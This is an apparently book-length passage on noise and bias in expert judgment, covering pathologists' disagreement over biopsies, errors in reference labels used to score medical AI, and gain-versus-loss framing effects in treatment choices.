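A separate survey gives some support. Pui and Feddersen, in *So, You Think You Can Underwrite?*, report that underwriters expected a colleague's costing of the same case to differ from their own by 27%, but the actual difference was 79%. They give neither the number of underwriters nor the formula for the difference, so the 79% can't be compared directly with the 55%, but the underwriters still underestimated their disagreement by a factor of about three.

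This disagreement can go unnoticed because normally only one underwriter prices each risk and only one judge passes each sentence, so there is no second figure to compare. Kahneman recalled that nobody in the insurance company had any idea of the disagreement until the audit compared several premiums for the same customer.

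## How far doctors disagree with each other and with themselves

Diagnosis differs from sentencing because there is usually a fact about the patient, such as whether a tumour has spread into the surrounding tissue. A doctor can be wrong about that fact even if every colleague agrees.

Pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope, usually make the final diagnosis of whether a lump is cancer, and often no later test checks their answer. Researchers who want to score pathologists or an AI system therefore tend to ask a panel of senior specialists and treat the panel's answer as correct. But the panel's answer is also a human judgment, with its own noise and bias.

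### 6,900 readings of breast biopsies

Breast tissue varies continuously from normal to cancerous, but pathologists have to sort it into categories. Atypia means abnormal-looking cells that raise a woman's later risk of cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means cancerous cells that are still inside the milk ducts, and invasive cancer has spread beyond them.

*Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and Carney, 2015) tested 115 pathologists from eight US states on these categories. Each pathologist read 60 of 240 cases, one glass slide per case, and knew only the woman's age and the biopsy type. Three internationally known specialists had already read all 240 slides separately, then met for four full days to agree on a reference diagnosis for each.

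The pathologists matched the reference in 5,194 of 6,900 readings (75.3%). The last column of the table shows how often the panel members' first readings matched the diagnosis they later agreed on.

| Panel's diagnosis | Cases | Pathologists matched it | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious | Panel members' first readings matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 72 | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
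| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

The three panel members agreed unanimously on only 75% of the cases before discussing them. Their individual first readings matched the final reference 90.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the other pathologists, but this comparison favors the panel because its members' own votes helped decide the reference. Elmore and colleagues had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses did.

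Unusual diagnoses by the panel don't explain the result, though. In 17 cases the panel had been split and its final diagnosis differed from the most common answer among the 115 pathologists. When Elmore and colleagues used the most common answer as the reference for those cases, agreement hardly changed. The mismatches were also spread widely across pathologists and cases, so a few bad readers didn't cause most of them. Pathologists who saw at least twenty breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five.

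### What the pathologists objected to

Newspapers took the study to mean that a quarter of biopsy reports might be wrong, and many pathologists were angry. In a discussion organised by the trade magazine CLP, David Dabbs, a pathologist in Pittsburgh, said that nobody in practice has to diagnose a woman from a single slide. Pathologists look at more slides, order special stains and show difficult cases to colleagues. Eric Walk of Roche Diagnostics added that 95% of the participants had no fellowship training in breast pathology.

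The use of a single slide may have mattered less than it seems, because the panel had chosen the one that best represented its diagnosis. The lack of consultation with colleagues is a stronger objection. Pathologists could partly tell which of their readings were likely to be wrong. They matched the panel in 82% of readings for which they wanted no second opinion, and in 63% of those for which they did. But the first group was much larger, and the percentages imply that it contained about 800 of the 1,706 mismatches, so nearly half would have remained even if second opinions had corrected every reading in the second group.

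Dabbs also argued that a diagnosis is partly a decision about what to do next. A pathologist who has only a needle sample and can't decide between atypia and DCIS may sensibly write "atypia", because a surgeon will then remove the whole area for full examination. Kenneth Bloom, another pathologist, made the same point to Titus (2015): "if we agree on the therapy, who cares what we call it?" Some of the apparent errors between atypia and DCIS could therefore be ordinary caution. The argument is less convincing for atypia that pathologists called benign, since a woman with atypia may need extra screening or preventive drugs.

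The critics were right about the mix of cases, since atypia made up 30% of the test but only 4–10% of real breast biopsies. Weaver, a co-author of the study, agreed in the letter *Breast pathology study* that estimating overall accuracy requires correcting for how common each diagnosis is. The same research group later made this correction for American women in their fifties. They estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses, consider 4.6% too serious, and consider 3.2% not serious enough.

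The correction makes the average look better and atypia look worse. The panel would confirm about 98% of invasive cancer diagnoses and 70% of DCIS diagnoses, but only 38% of atypia diagnoses. The 48% in the table is the share of the panel's atypia cases that pathologists also called atypia. A patient has only her own pathologist's diagnosis, so the 38% is the figure that applies to her. It is lower because most biopsies are benign, and even a low rate of over-reading among them produces more false reports of atypia than true ones.

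Ordinary hospital records show disagreement too. *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* used the routine reports of 4,901 Dutch patients. In one laboratory, one pathologist gave the middle of three grades to 15% of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) cases and another gave it to 77%. They saw different patients, but probably a similar mix. Some pathologists had graded only ten cases, so chance must account for part of that gap, and pathologists differed significantly from their own colleagues in just two of the eight laboratories examined. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine pathologists graded the same set of about 425 slides, and some still tended to grade low and others high, which is level noise.

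Disagreement with an expert panel can also be mostly in one direction. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* describes a test in which 85 pathologists and trainees graded prostate cancers. They gave a lower grade than the panel in 22.5% of readings and a higher one in 7.0%. Without following the patients, nobody can tell whether the readers graded too low or the panel graded too high.

### The same slides nine months later

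The breast biopsy research also measured occasion noise, which the sentencing studies did not. Forty-nine of the pathologists read their 60 slides again at least nine months after the first round.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Two different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |

Pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis of atypia only about half the time, not much more often than they agreed with another pathologist's.

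The two columns give a rough estimate of how much of the noise is occasion noise. Two readings by one pathologist can differ only through occasion noise, while readings by two pathologists can also differ because of their lasting habits. For labels, the share of squared noise that comes from the occasion is the first rate of disagreement divided by the second:

atypia: (100 − 53) / (100 − 43) = 47 / 57 = 82%

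The figures for the other three categories are between 70% and 76%. These figures are approximate because the 49 pathologists who came back may differ from those in the second column. Still, it seems that most of the disagreement would remain if every pathologist had the same training and opinions.

Bloom also told Titus that he didn't want to call the differences disagreements, because pathologists learn different philosophies from their mentors. That might explain why two pathologists differ, but it can't explain why one pathologist changes her answer about the same slide.

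Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, report both kinds of figure for a simpler judgment: the percentage of tumour cells that stain for the protein PD-L1, as estimated by a pathologist. In Europe, a score of 50% or more can qualify a lung cancer patient for the drug pembrolizumab on its own as a first treatment. In 2016 and 2017, 751 pathologists took a course on the scoring and then a test with many cases close to the cutoffs.

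The doctors put 87.3% of samples on the same side of the 50% cutoff as a panel of three experts did. Some of them scored 15 of the cases again the next day under new labels, and 91.4% of the second scores fell on the same side as the first, so about one in twelve changed sides. The changes went in both directions in similar numbers, 171 up and 207 down, as one would expect of noise. With a 1% cutoff, agreement was about 96% both with the panel and from one day to the next.

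These numbers are probably better than they would be in ordinary practice, because the pathologists had all just had the same lesson and a day is short enough to remember a case. The company that ran the courses also wrote the paper. In one case the panel's answer looks doubtful. The panel had settled on 60%, but the pathologists' average was 44.6%, and nearly half of them placed the sample below the cutoff. The scoring counted all of the answers below the cutoff as errors.

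### The rest of medicine

Dlugos and colleagues found their 14 studies of noise by searching PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for "noise" or "random variability" together with "medical decision making". They took 11 studies from the 2,082 results and three more from reference lists. The total is probably small because of the search terms more than a lack of research. Pathologists write about "concordance" and "reproducibility" instead, and none of the breast biopsy studies is among the 14, although the main one had been out for eight years.

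The review's counts of each type of noise are hard to use because Dlugos and colleagues equate level noise with disagreement between doctors and pattern noise with one doctor's inconsistency, which isn't what the terms mean in Kahneman's book. For example, they list an intensive care study under stable pattern noise, but the differences in that study were level noise, since some doctors ordered many interventions and others few, whatever the case.

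In a 1982 survey, surgeons answered questions about the same 19 cases on two occasions. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. More than 90% of the surgeons agreed in only five of the 19. The survey also included nine control cases, and more than 95% of the surgeons agreed in eight of them, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In another study, neurosurgeons estimated a patient's chance of recovering from a severe brain injury, and the middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 40%.

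Doctors also disagree when they grade medical advice from AI systems. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on whether AI answers met particular criteria. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in the doctors' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between the criteria explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either.

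Borgohain and Mariathas treat that whole remainder as pattern noise and occasion noise, which overestimates the noise because the remainder also includes real differences between good answers that pass a criterion and bad answers that fail it. A better estimate starts from how often doctors disagree. Two doctors who grade the same case disagree about 22% of the time. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, squared noise is half of that, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18, so noise of all kinds is about 61% of the variance. Level noise is only about 4% of the squared noise, compared with 35% in the 1981 sentencing survey.

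The odds that the doctors disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a question left out information they needed. Questions to which medicine has no clear answer did not raise the odds. This is mildly encouraging because test writers can add missing information, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Three specialists mark the same retinas

Doctors on a panel can agree on a diagnosis and still disagree about almost all the signs it is supposed to be based on. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) asked three senior specialists to outline four kinds of diabetic damage, including haemorrhages, in 51 photographs of the back of the eye. Developers use outlines like these to train and test AI systems.

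On average, 38% of the lesions that one specialist marked had no match from either of the other two. To compare two specialists' outlines, Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues divided the area both had marked by the area at least one had marked. Identical outlines would give 1, and the average was 0.16. For lesions that both specialists had found, the average was only 0.47.

Some disagreements had trivial causes. One specialist turned up the contrast more often and marked four times as many haemorrhages as the others. The drawing tool's default brush was ten pixels wide, and many of the marked lesions were therefore exactly ten pixels wide. A few of the spots marked as tiny bulges in blood vessels were dust on the camera lens. Other disagreements were harder to resolve. When two of the specialists went back over small red spots that they had classified differently, they still could not agree.

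Screening guidelines define the severity of the disease partly by counting lesions such as haemorrhages. When Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues applied these rules to each specialist's outlines, the grades for the specialist who marked the most haemorrhages were far too severe. But when the same three specialists graded the photographs by eye, they agreed well, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92, compared with 0.74 under the rules. So experts can agree on a diagnosis without agreeing on the evidence for it, and an AI developer who needs the outlines can't infer their quality from the grades.

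In a second round, one of the seniors and two junior specialists corrected outlines that an AI model had already drawn on 16 of the photographs. The overlap rose to 0.71, but much of this agreement came from keeping the model's work. About 90% of the final lesions came straight from the model, and the specialists changed the outlines of only four of those they kept.

### When the reference is wrong

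Suppose a medical AI labels each case "tumour" or "no tumour", and the reference labels it is tested against are wrong in 10% of cases. An AI that is always right will disagree with the reference in those cases and score 90%. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether the disagreements were the AI's errors or the reference's.

The effect changes if the AI and the reference tend to be wrong about the same patients. With only two answers, they then give the same wrong answer, and the test counts it as correct. In general:

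measured score = 1 − AI's error rate − reference's error rate + 2 × share of cases where both are wrong

Here are the results for a reference with a 10% error rate:

| AI system | True accuracy | Both wrong | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Errors unrelated to the reference's | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Shares half of the reference's errors | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Shares all of the reference's errors | 90% | 10% | 100% |

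The system that copies every mistake in the reference scores ten points higher than the perfect one. The score overstates an AI's accuracy whenever the AI is also wrong in more than half of the cases that the reference gets wrong. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the same pattern, in which errors unrelated to the reference's errors usually make a system look worse than it is, while strongly related ones can make it look better.

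Overall accuracy can also hide how badly a faulty reference distorts other measures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, and the reference labels are wrong for 10% of the scans with tumours and 10% of those without. Then 140 scans are labelled positive, but only 45 of them show a tumour. A perfect AI would flag all 50 scans with tumours, but these include only 45 of the 140 labelled positive, so its measured detection rate would be 32%.

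An AI and its reference are likely to share errors when the reference comes from the same image that the AI sees. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33, the reference was a person's reading of the same image, and only eight used an independent reference. In one study of human jaws, readers of a single ordinary dental X-ray found 16% of the diseased roots that tissue examination revealed, while readers of three-dimensional scans found 89%. In a study of dogs, the figure for ordinary X-rays was 77%. An AI that learned from people's readings of X-rays could match those readings almost perfectly and still miss most of the disease.

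Letting an AI draft the reference creates the same risk. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues compared a simple model of theirs with an existing set of expert outlines, which specialists had made by correcting another model's drafts. The overlap was 0.43, far above the 0.16 between experts, and they conclude that models seem to reproduce expert outlines better than experts do. Some of that overlap, however, may reflect agreement between the two models. A similar problem arises in radiology, where developers now use language models to turn written reports into reference labels. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) warns that mistakes in those labels distort the measured performance of the system being tested.

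Published labels seldom show how much doctors disagreed about them. Tokatlı (2026), in *Problem Formulation Outweighs Loss-Function Choice in Deep-Learning Cervical Vertebral Maturation Staging*, used a public set of 1,000 X-rays in which the shape of the neck bones indicates how far a patient has grown. Two junior orthodontists had agreed on the stage in only 36.3% of the images. Two senior colleagues then relabelled the images together and agreed on 906, and other experts settled the remaining 94. Because the senior orthodontists worked together, their agreement is weak evidence that each would have chosen the same stage alone. The public set gives only one label per image, so its users can't see any of this disagreement.

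Giving the panel more information than the people or systems being tested makes the reference better. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) studied children with brittle bones. Two radiologists set the reference using earlier X-rays and the reason for each examination, which the seven test readers did not have. The AI was right in 74.8% of examinations and the readers in 83.4%. This gap could still overstate the readers' advantage, because radiologists may share reading habits with the panel that the AI lacks.

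Researchers can sometimes check how much the choice of reference matters by scoring the same answers against two sets of labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people without medical training, many of them adolescents, labelled medical images with and without AI help. How much the AI seemed to help depended strongly on whether the scoring used the dataset's original labels or an independent radiologist's. Extraverts also seemed less accurate under the original labels, but that link disappeared under the radiologist's.

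## How gain and loss wording changes medical choices

In the studies of diagnosis, every doctor looked at the same slide or photograph. But patients choosing between treatments usually rely on a description of the possible outcomes, and whoever writes it must choose whether to report how many people live or how many die.

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the classic test of how much wording matters. Tversky and Kahneman told students at two North American universities that experts expected an unusual disease to kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes to combat it. Two groups read different descriptions of the programmes.

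| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% |

The two rows describe the same programmes, since 400 of the 600 die if 200 survive. Each programme saves 200 people on average. People can reasonably prefer the sure programme because they dislike gambling with lives, or the gamble because they can't accept 400 certain deaths. But the wording shouldn't affect their choice, and here it changed the share of students choosing the sure programme by 50 percentage points. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the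 same reversal among university staff and doctors.

### The curve behind the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their 1979 theory of risky choice. According to the theory, people see each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. People who read "200 people will be saved" start from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, while those who read "400 people will die" start from no deaths and see each death as a loss.

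People then value the gains and losses, and each further unit matters a little less than the one before. The difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120, and the same holds for losses. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted formulas to the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles for money. With their median figures, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x costs 2.25 times x^0.88. The same exponent gives these values for the disease problem:

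saving 200 for sure: 200^0.88 = 105.9

a 1/3 chance of saving 600: 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8

losing 400 for sure: 400^0.88 = 194.9

a 2/3 chance of losing 600: 2/3 × 600^0.88 = 185.7

The sure gain is worth 14% more than its gamble, and the sure loss is 5% worse than its gamble, so the formula predicts a preference for the sure programme in the first wording and for the gamble in the second. This reversal comes entirely from the bend in the curve, and any exponent between 0 and 1 would produce it. The extra weight on losses, which people often give as the reason for the effect, plays no part. These figures leave out that factor of 2.25 because it applies to both losses and can't change which is larger.

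Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with weights. Moderate and high probabilities count for less than their face value, and small ones count for more. If a two-thirds chance had a weight of 0.6 (an invented figure), the gamble in the second wording would count as a loss of 167 instead of 185.7 and compare even more favorably with 400 certain deaths.

People give full weight to outcomes that are certain, and this can reverse their choices even when every option is described in terms of deaths. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic questions, most people thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100. When both probabilities were divided by ten, they preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. In a third version, there was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease. If it did, one programme would lose 75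 lives for certain and the other would have an 80% chance of losing 100. If it didn't, neither would lose any. The overall chances were again 10% and 8%, but people chose as if the 75 deaths were certain.

The theory predicts less accurately how many people will change their choice. Taken literally, it implies that everyone with this curve picks the sure programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second, but 28% of the students picked the gamble in the first and 22% picked the sure programme in the second. Tversky and Kahneman called the theory approximate and incomplete, and said the curve doesn't describe everybody.

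### How large the effect is in later studies

Psychologists usually report the size of framing effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in units of their standard deviation. When people choose between two options, a 50-percentage-point difference in how often the two groups pick one of them corresponds to a d of about 1.2, and a 25-point difference to about 0.5.

Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 25 of them American. They found a d of 0.60, or a gap of roughly 29 points between the two wordings. The gap varied little with where participants lived or whether they answered online. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied the problem, replacing human lives with money, animals or crops and changing the probabilities, the numbers and the order of the options. The gap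 averaged 26 points.

Averages over more varied framing experiments are similar or lower. Kühberger (1998) pooled more than 100 studies with about 30,000 people and found an average effect size of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) repeated the analysis with newer studies, corrected for journals' preference for positive results, and got 0.52. For moral judgments, McDonald (2021) found an average of 0.50 in experiments that gave different people different wordings. The full analysis covered 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found some signs of publication bias. The effect is real, but a fair guess is that it is usually about half the size seen in the 1981 students.

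*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) put the problem to people who were living through an epidemic, using a survey of 1,000 Americans from the autumn of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents imagined being in charge of their state's pandemic policy and chose between two ways of loosening restrictions. The share choosing the sure option differed by only about 5 percentage points between wordings, a difference that chance could easily explain.

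The rest of the evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that framing effects disappear when people take the decision seriously. Gaines collected 11 other estimates from 2020, and although none was as large as the original, most were at least as large as the one from Klein and colleagues. In Gaines's own survey, the gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID and 6 points among those who didn't. That is the opposite of what we would expect if taking the decision seriously reduced the effect, though the first group had only 134 people, so the difference could be chance.

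Gaines had also written "save 200 of those 600 people" in the positive version, which makes the other 400 harder to overlook. This probably isn't the main reason for the small gap, because the answers to the negative version, which had no such change, differed more from the 1981 results.

### Surgery or radiation

A year after the disease problem appeared, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, tested wording on a choice that patients actually face. They asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. These were the figures:

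| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Some respondents saw the numbers of people alive and others saw the numbers of dead.

Neither treatment is obviously better. Ten patients die almost immediately from surgery, but 12 more are alive after five years than with radiation. Assuming survival falls linearly between the dates, the average patient lives for about 2.8 of the first five years after surgery and 2.9 after radiation. The choice therefore depends mostly on how someone weighs the years beyond the first five against the risk of dying immediately.

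In the experiment, 75% of people overall chose surgery when they read about survival and 58% when they read about death, according to *Numbers do not add up!* by Macchi and Zulato (2021), who later repeated the experiment. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports a wider gap, from 82% to 56%, among 553 respondents. Those respondents make up fewer than half of the people in the experiment, so the two sets of figures probably cover different versions of the question. The effect was no smaller among experienced doctors, or among business students with statistical training, than among patients.

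McNeil and colleagues also found that more people chose surgery when they were told the names of the treatments, and more chose it when they read about life expectancy instead of the numbers alive or dead at each date. These aren't pure framing effects, because treatment names and life expectancy both add information that the survival figures leave out.

### Why the riskier treatment gains

Positive wording drew people towards the safe option in the disease problem, but in the lung cancer problem it drew them towards surgery, which can kill within days. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people with operable lung cancer and found several so averse to the chance of immediate death that radiation seemed the better treatment for them.

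Psychologists call the lung cancer result a reverse framing effect, but the lung cancer and disease problems have different structures. The disease problem offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average. In the lung cancer problem, both treatments are gambles for the patient, and the wording changes how large the differences between them seem. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems like a bigger change than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

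The same curve leads to this result. Treating the numbers of patients as gains in one wording and as losses in the other, again with an exponent of 0.88, gives a value of 5.1 for the difference between 90 and 100 survivors (100^0.88 − 90^0.88). The difference between 10 deaths and none has a value of 7.6. Here are all three dates:

| Date | Which treatment is ahead | Value of the lead, survival wording | Value of the lead, mortality wording |
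|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | Radiation, by 10 patients | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| After one year | Radiation, by 9 patients | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| After five years | Surgery, by 12 patients | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The mortality wording makes radiation's two early advantages look larger and surgery's later advantage look smaller. Prospect theory can therefore explain, without a new formula, why positive wording favours the safe option in one problem and the riskier option in the other. But this calculation applies the theory loosely, because the numbers are probabilities for someone choosing a treatment, and the theory has separate rules for probabilities.

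A simpler explanation is that people like things better when they are described positively. Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, call this attribute framing, and it doesn't require a gamble. Minced beef sounds better described as 80% lean than as 20% fat. Nobody dies during radiation treatment, so its early results sound good whether they are described in terms of survival or deaths. Surgery's early results sound good only in terms of survival, so that wording improves surgery's appeal more.

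### Adding up the dead

Macchi and Zulato suspected that many readers had misunderstood the numbers. In the mortality version, of 100 surgery patients, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. Each figure includes the earlier deaths, but people expect each new number in a conversation to tell them something new, so they may add the three together. That gives 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths after surgery and 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 after radiation. Surgery then looks deadlier in the long run, although by five years it leads to 66 deaths against 78 for radiation. The survival version makes this mistake less likely because 90, 68 and 34 are obviously the survivors from the same 100 people.

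A group of 150 students in Milan first answered the original problem. In the survival version, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% in the mortality version. Medical and statistics students showed the effect too. Several participants remarked that the deaths added up to more than 100, and some chose radiation anyway because its total was lower.

Another 180 students then took part in a direct test. Half read the original format, and half read a version in which 10 die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. The survival wording also changed slightly, to "68 of these" and "34 of these".

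| Format | Chose surgery, survival wording | Chose surgery, mortality wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 22.2% | 42.2 points |
| Reworded | 73.3% | 71.1% | 2.2 points |

In a third experiment, 430 people read only about deaths. With the original format, 17.0% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% for the "more" format and 59.1% for a format that gave the deaths within each period. About half of those who read the original format said the numbers were wrong, compared with roughly one in nine for the other two. Of the people who chose radiation after reading the original format, 45% justified their choice by citing its long-term results, which are worse than surgery's.

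This is good evidence that the original mortality wording misleads people, but weaker evidence that clear numbers eliminate the framing effect. Only 45 students read each version in the second experiment, so the gap of 2.2 points has a margin of error of about 18 points, and a true gap of 17 points, the size of McNeil's, would fit the data. The reduction of 40 points has a margin of about 26, so the new wording almost certainly shrank the effect, but the experiment is too small to show whether any of it remained.

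The original wording also produced much larger gaps in Milan, 61 and 42 points, compared with 17 in 1982. Perhaps the Italian translation was easier to misread, or students in a hurry added up numbers that McNeil's doctors and patients had understood. An error that explains most of the 42-point gap in Milan may not explain the 17-point gap in the original study. None of Macchi and Zulato's participants were choosing a treatment for themselves, and 80% of those in the third experiment were women.

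Macchi and Zulato describe misreading as one possible interpretation, because people may have miscounted without noticing, or chosen on instinct and thought of a reason afterwards. They compared groups that read different formats, and did not report whether the people who thought the numbers were wrong were the ones who chose radiation. The third experiment had no survival version, so it can't measure a framing effect. In two earlier attempts to separate the periods, Almashat and colleagues (2008) still found a framing effect and Tengs (1987) did not, but both samples were small.

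I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* describes a postal survey of doctors and recent hospital patients in Geneva. Each person read one description of an invented trial and said whether the new drug was more effective than the old one.

| Description of the results | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
|---|---|---|
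| 96% survive with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% die with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| The new drug reduces deaths by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three descriptions | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The first two rows are equivalent, yet they differ by 15 to 17 points, close to McNeil's gap. Readers adding up cumulative deaths can't explain this difference, so wording must also matter in some other way. The third row isn't a fair comparison, because a fall from 60% to 40% would also reduce deaths by a third. Rating a drug is also a different task from choosing one to take.

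### What the wording may tell a listener

All of this assumes that the two descriptions mean the same thing to the reader. Sher and McKenzie argued in 2006 that logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was. Similarly, a surgeon who says that 90 out of 100 patients survive may be recommending the operation or hinting that the figure is better than usual, and a patient who takes the hint isn't making a mistake.

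A narrower version of this argument concerns how people read numbers. "I have two children" normally means exactly two, but "you need 200 dollars for the deposit" means at least 200. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the sure programme saves more people on average than the gamble. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the sure programme saves fewer. Choosing the sure programme in the first case and the gamble in the second would then be consistent. Mandel (2014) reported that most people read the numbers as minimums, and that the framing effect disappeared when the question specified exact numbers.

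The original question included an instruction to assume that the scientific estimates were exact, but readers may not have applied it to the word "200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) used instructions, examples and quizzes to teach participants explicitly that if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. Participants who understood this still showed a clear framing effect. The effect therefore doesn't depend on reading the numbers as minimums, although that reading can increase it.

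Experiments that delete part of the question count against several explanations of the framing effect. The gamble is usually described as a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will. Kühberger and Tanner (2010) found that the effect disappeared when they left out the chance that nobody would be saved, and later experiments confirmed this with other probabilities. The sure option still said "200 people will be saved", so the effect should have remained if readers took this to mean at least 200. It should also have remained according to prospect theory, in which saving nobody has a value of zero and adds nothing to the gamble's total value.

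Fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna developed with Charles Brainerd, explains this result better. It holds that people reduce such options to their gist, so they choose between saving some people and perhaps saving nobody. That contrast is lost when the wording leaves out the possibility that nobody is saved. The framing effect also tends to disappear when the sure option states both outcomes, 200 saved and 400 dead. This finding fits fuzzy-trace theory and the "at least" reading about equally well.

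Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1986 that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the chooser, on reflection, would see them as the same problem. This standard for a mistake doesn't require the descriptions to be equivalent in every conversation. Kahneman later recalled, in a passage that Gaines quotes, that public-health officials reacted with "embarrassed silence" when they learned how inconsistent their group's answers had been. If the wording had given them a good reason to choose differently, somebody would probably have said so. But this is only an anecdote, and the officials may have been reluctant to argue with the psychologist who had just tested them.

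An experiment with money gives firmer evidence that presentation can lead people to make choices they would otherwise reject. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions together, one about gains and one about losses. The most popular pair of answers, chosen by 73%, amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Another pair, chosen by 3%, gave the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another group saw the pairs already added up, all 86 people chose the better one. No hint in the wording could justify the first group's preference for the worse pair. But those students failed to combine two decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that people who respond to survival figures are making the same kind of error.

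The argument that wording hints at what the speaker knows or thinks is probably stronger for patients talking to a doctor than for students answering a questionnaire. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so it gives the reader no information. Doctors usually know more than they say and often have a view, which their wording may reveal.

### Choices that patients make for real

The few studies outside the laboratory give less reason for concern, but they are not very sensitive. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting (1989) followed 100 breast cancer patients and their doctors as they decided on treatment after the initial therapy. Siminoff and Fetting expected patients who heard mostly about bad outcomes to choose more aggressive, nonstandard treatments, but found no significant association between framing and either the choice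 of treatment or whether patients accepted their doctors' advice.

Siminoff and Fetting concluded that spoken explanations and more important considerations weaken the effect of wording in practice. They may be right, since a patient can ask questions and also has the doctor's recommendation, her family's opinions and her own fear of the treatment to consider. But with 100 patients split evenly between two wordings, a difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as McNeil's. They also noticed that doctors explained things in routine ways and framed the outcomes similarly for all patients, whatever the severity of the disease. With so little variation in the wording, the study had little chance of detecting an effect. And since nobody assigned the wording at random, other differences between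 the doctors could have hidden or imitated an effect.

*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (2022) reports a later, far larger experiment, with 15,929 people in 84 countries. Some read that they could protect themselves and others by following certain steps, and some read that they could endanger themselves and others by not following them. The second message made people more anxious but had little other effect on their judgments or intentions. A threatening tone alone doesn't seem to change much. But both messages recommended the same behaviour, and readers didn't have to weigh an early risk against a later benefit, as they do in the lung cancer problem.

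Gaines's 2025 paper doesn't settle whether wording changes real decisions, because its respondents had no power over pandemic policy. Gaines suggests looking for framing effects in how the public responded to officials who spoke of saving lives or of losing them. A randomised trial in which patients heard different wordings before real treatment decisions would be a more direct test, but a hospital might hesitate to give some patients a description it expects to mislead them.

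### One choice on the record

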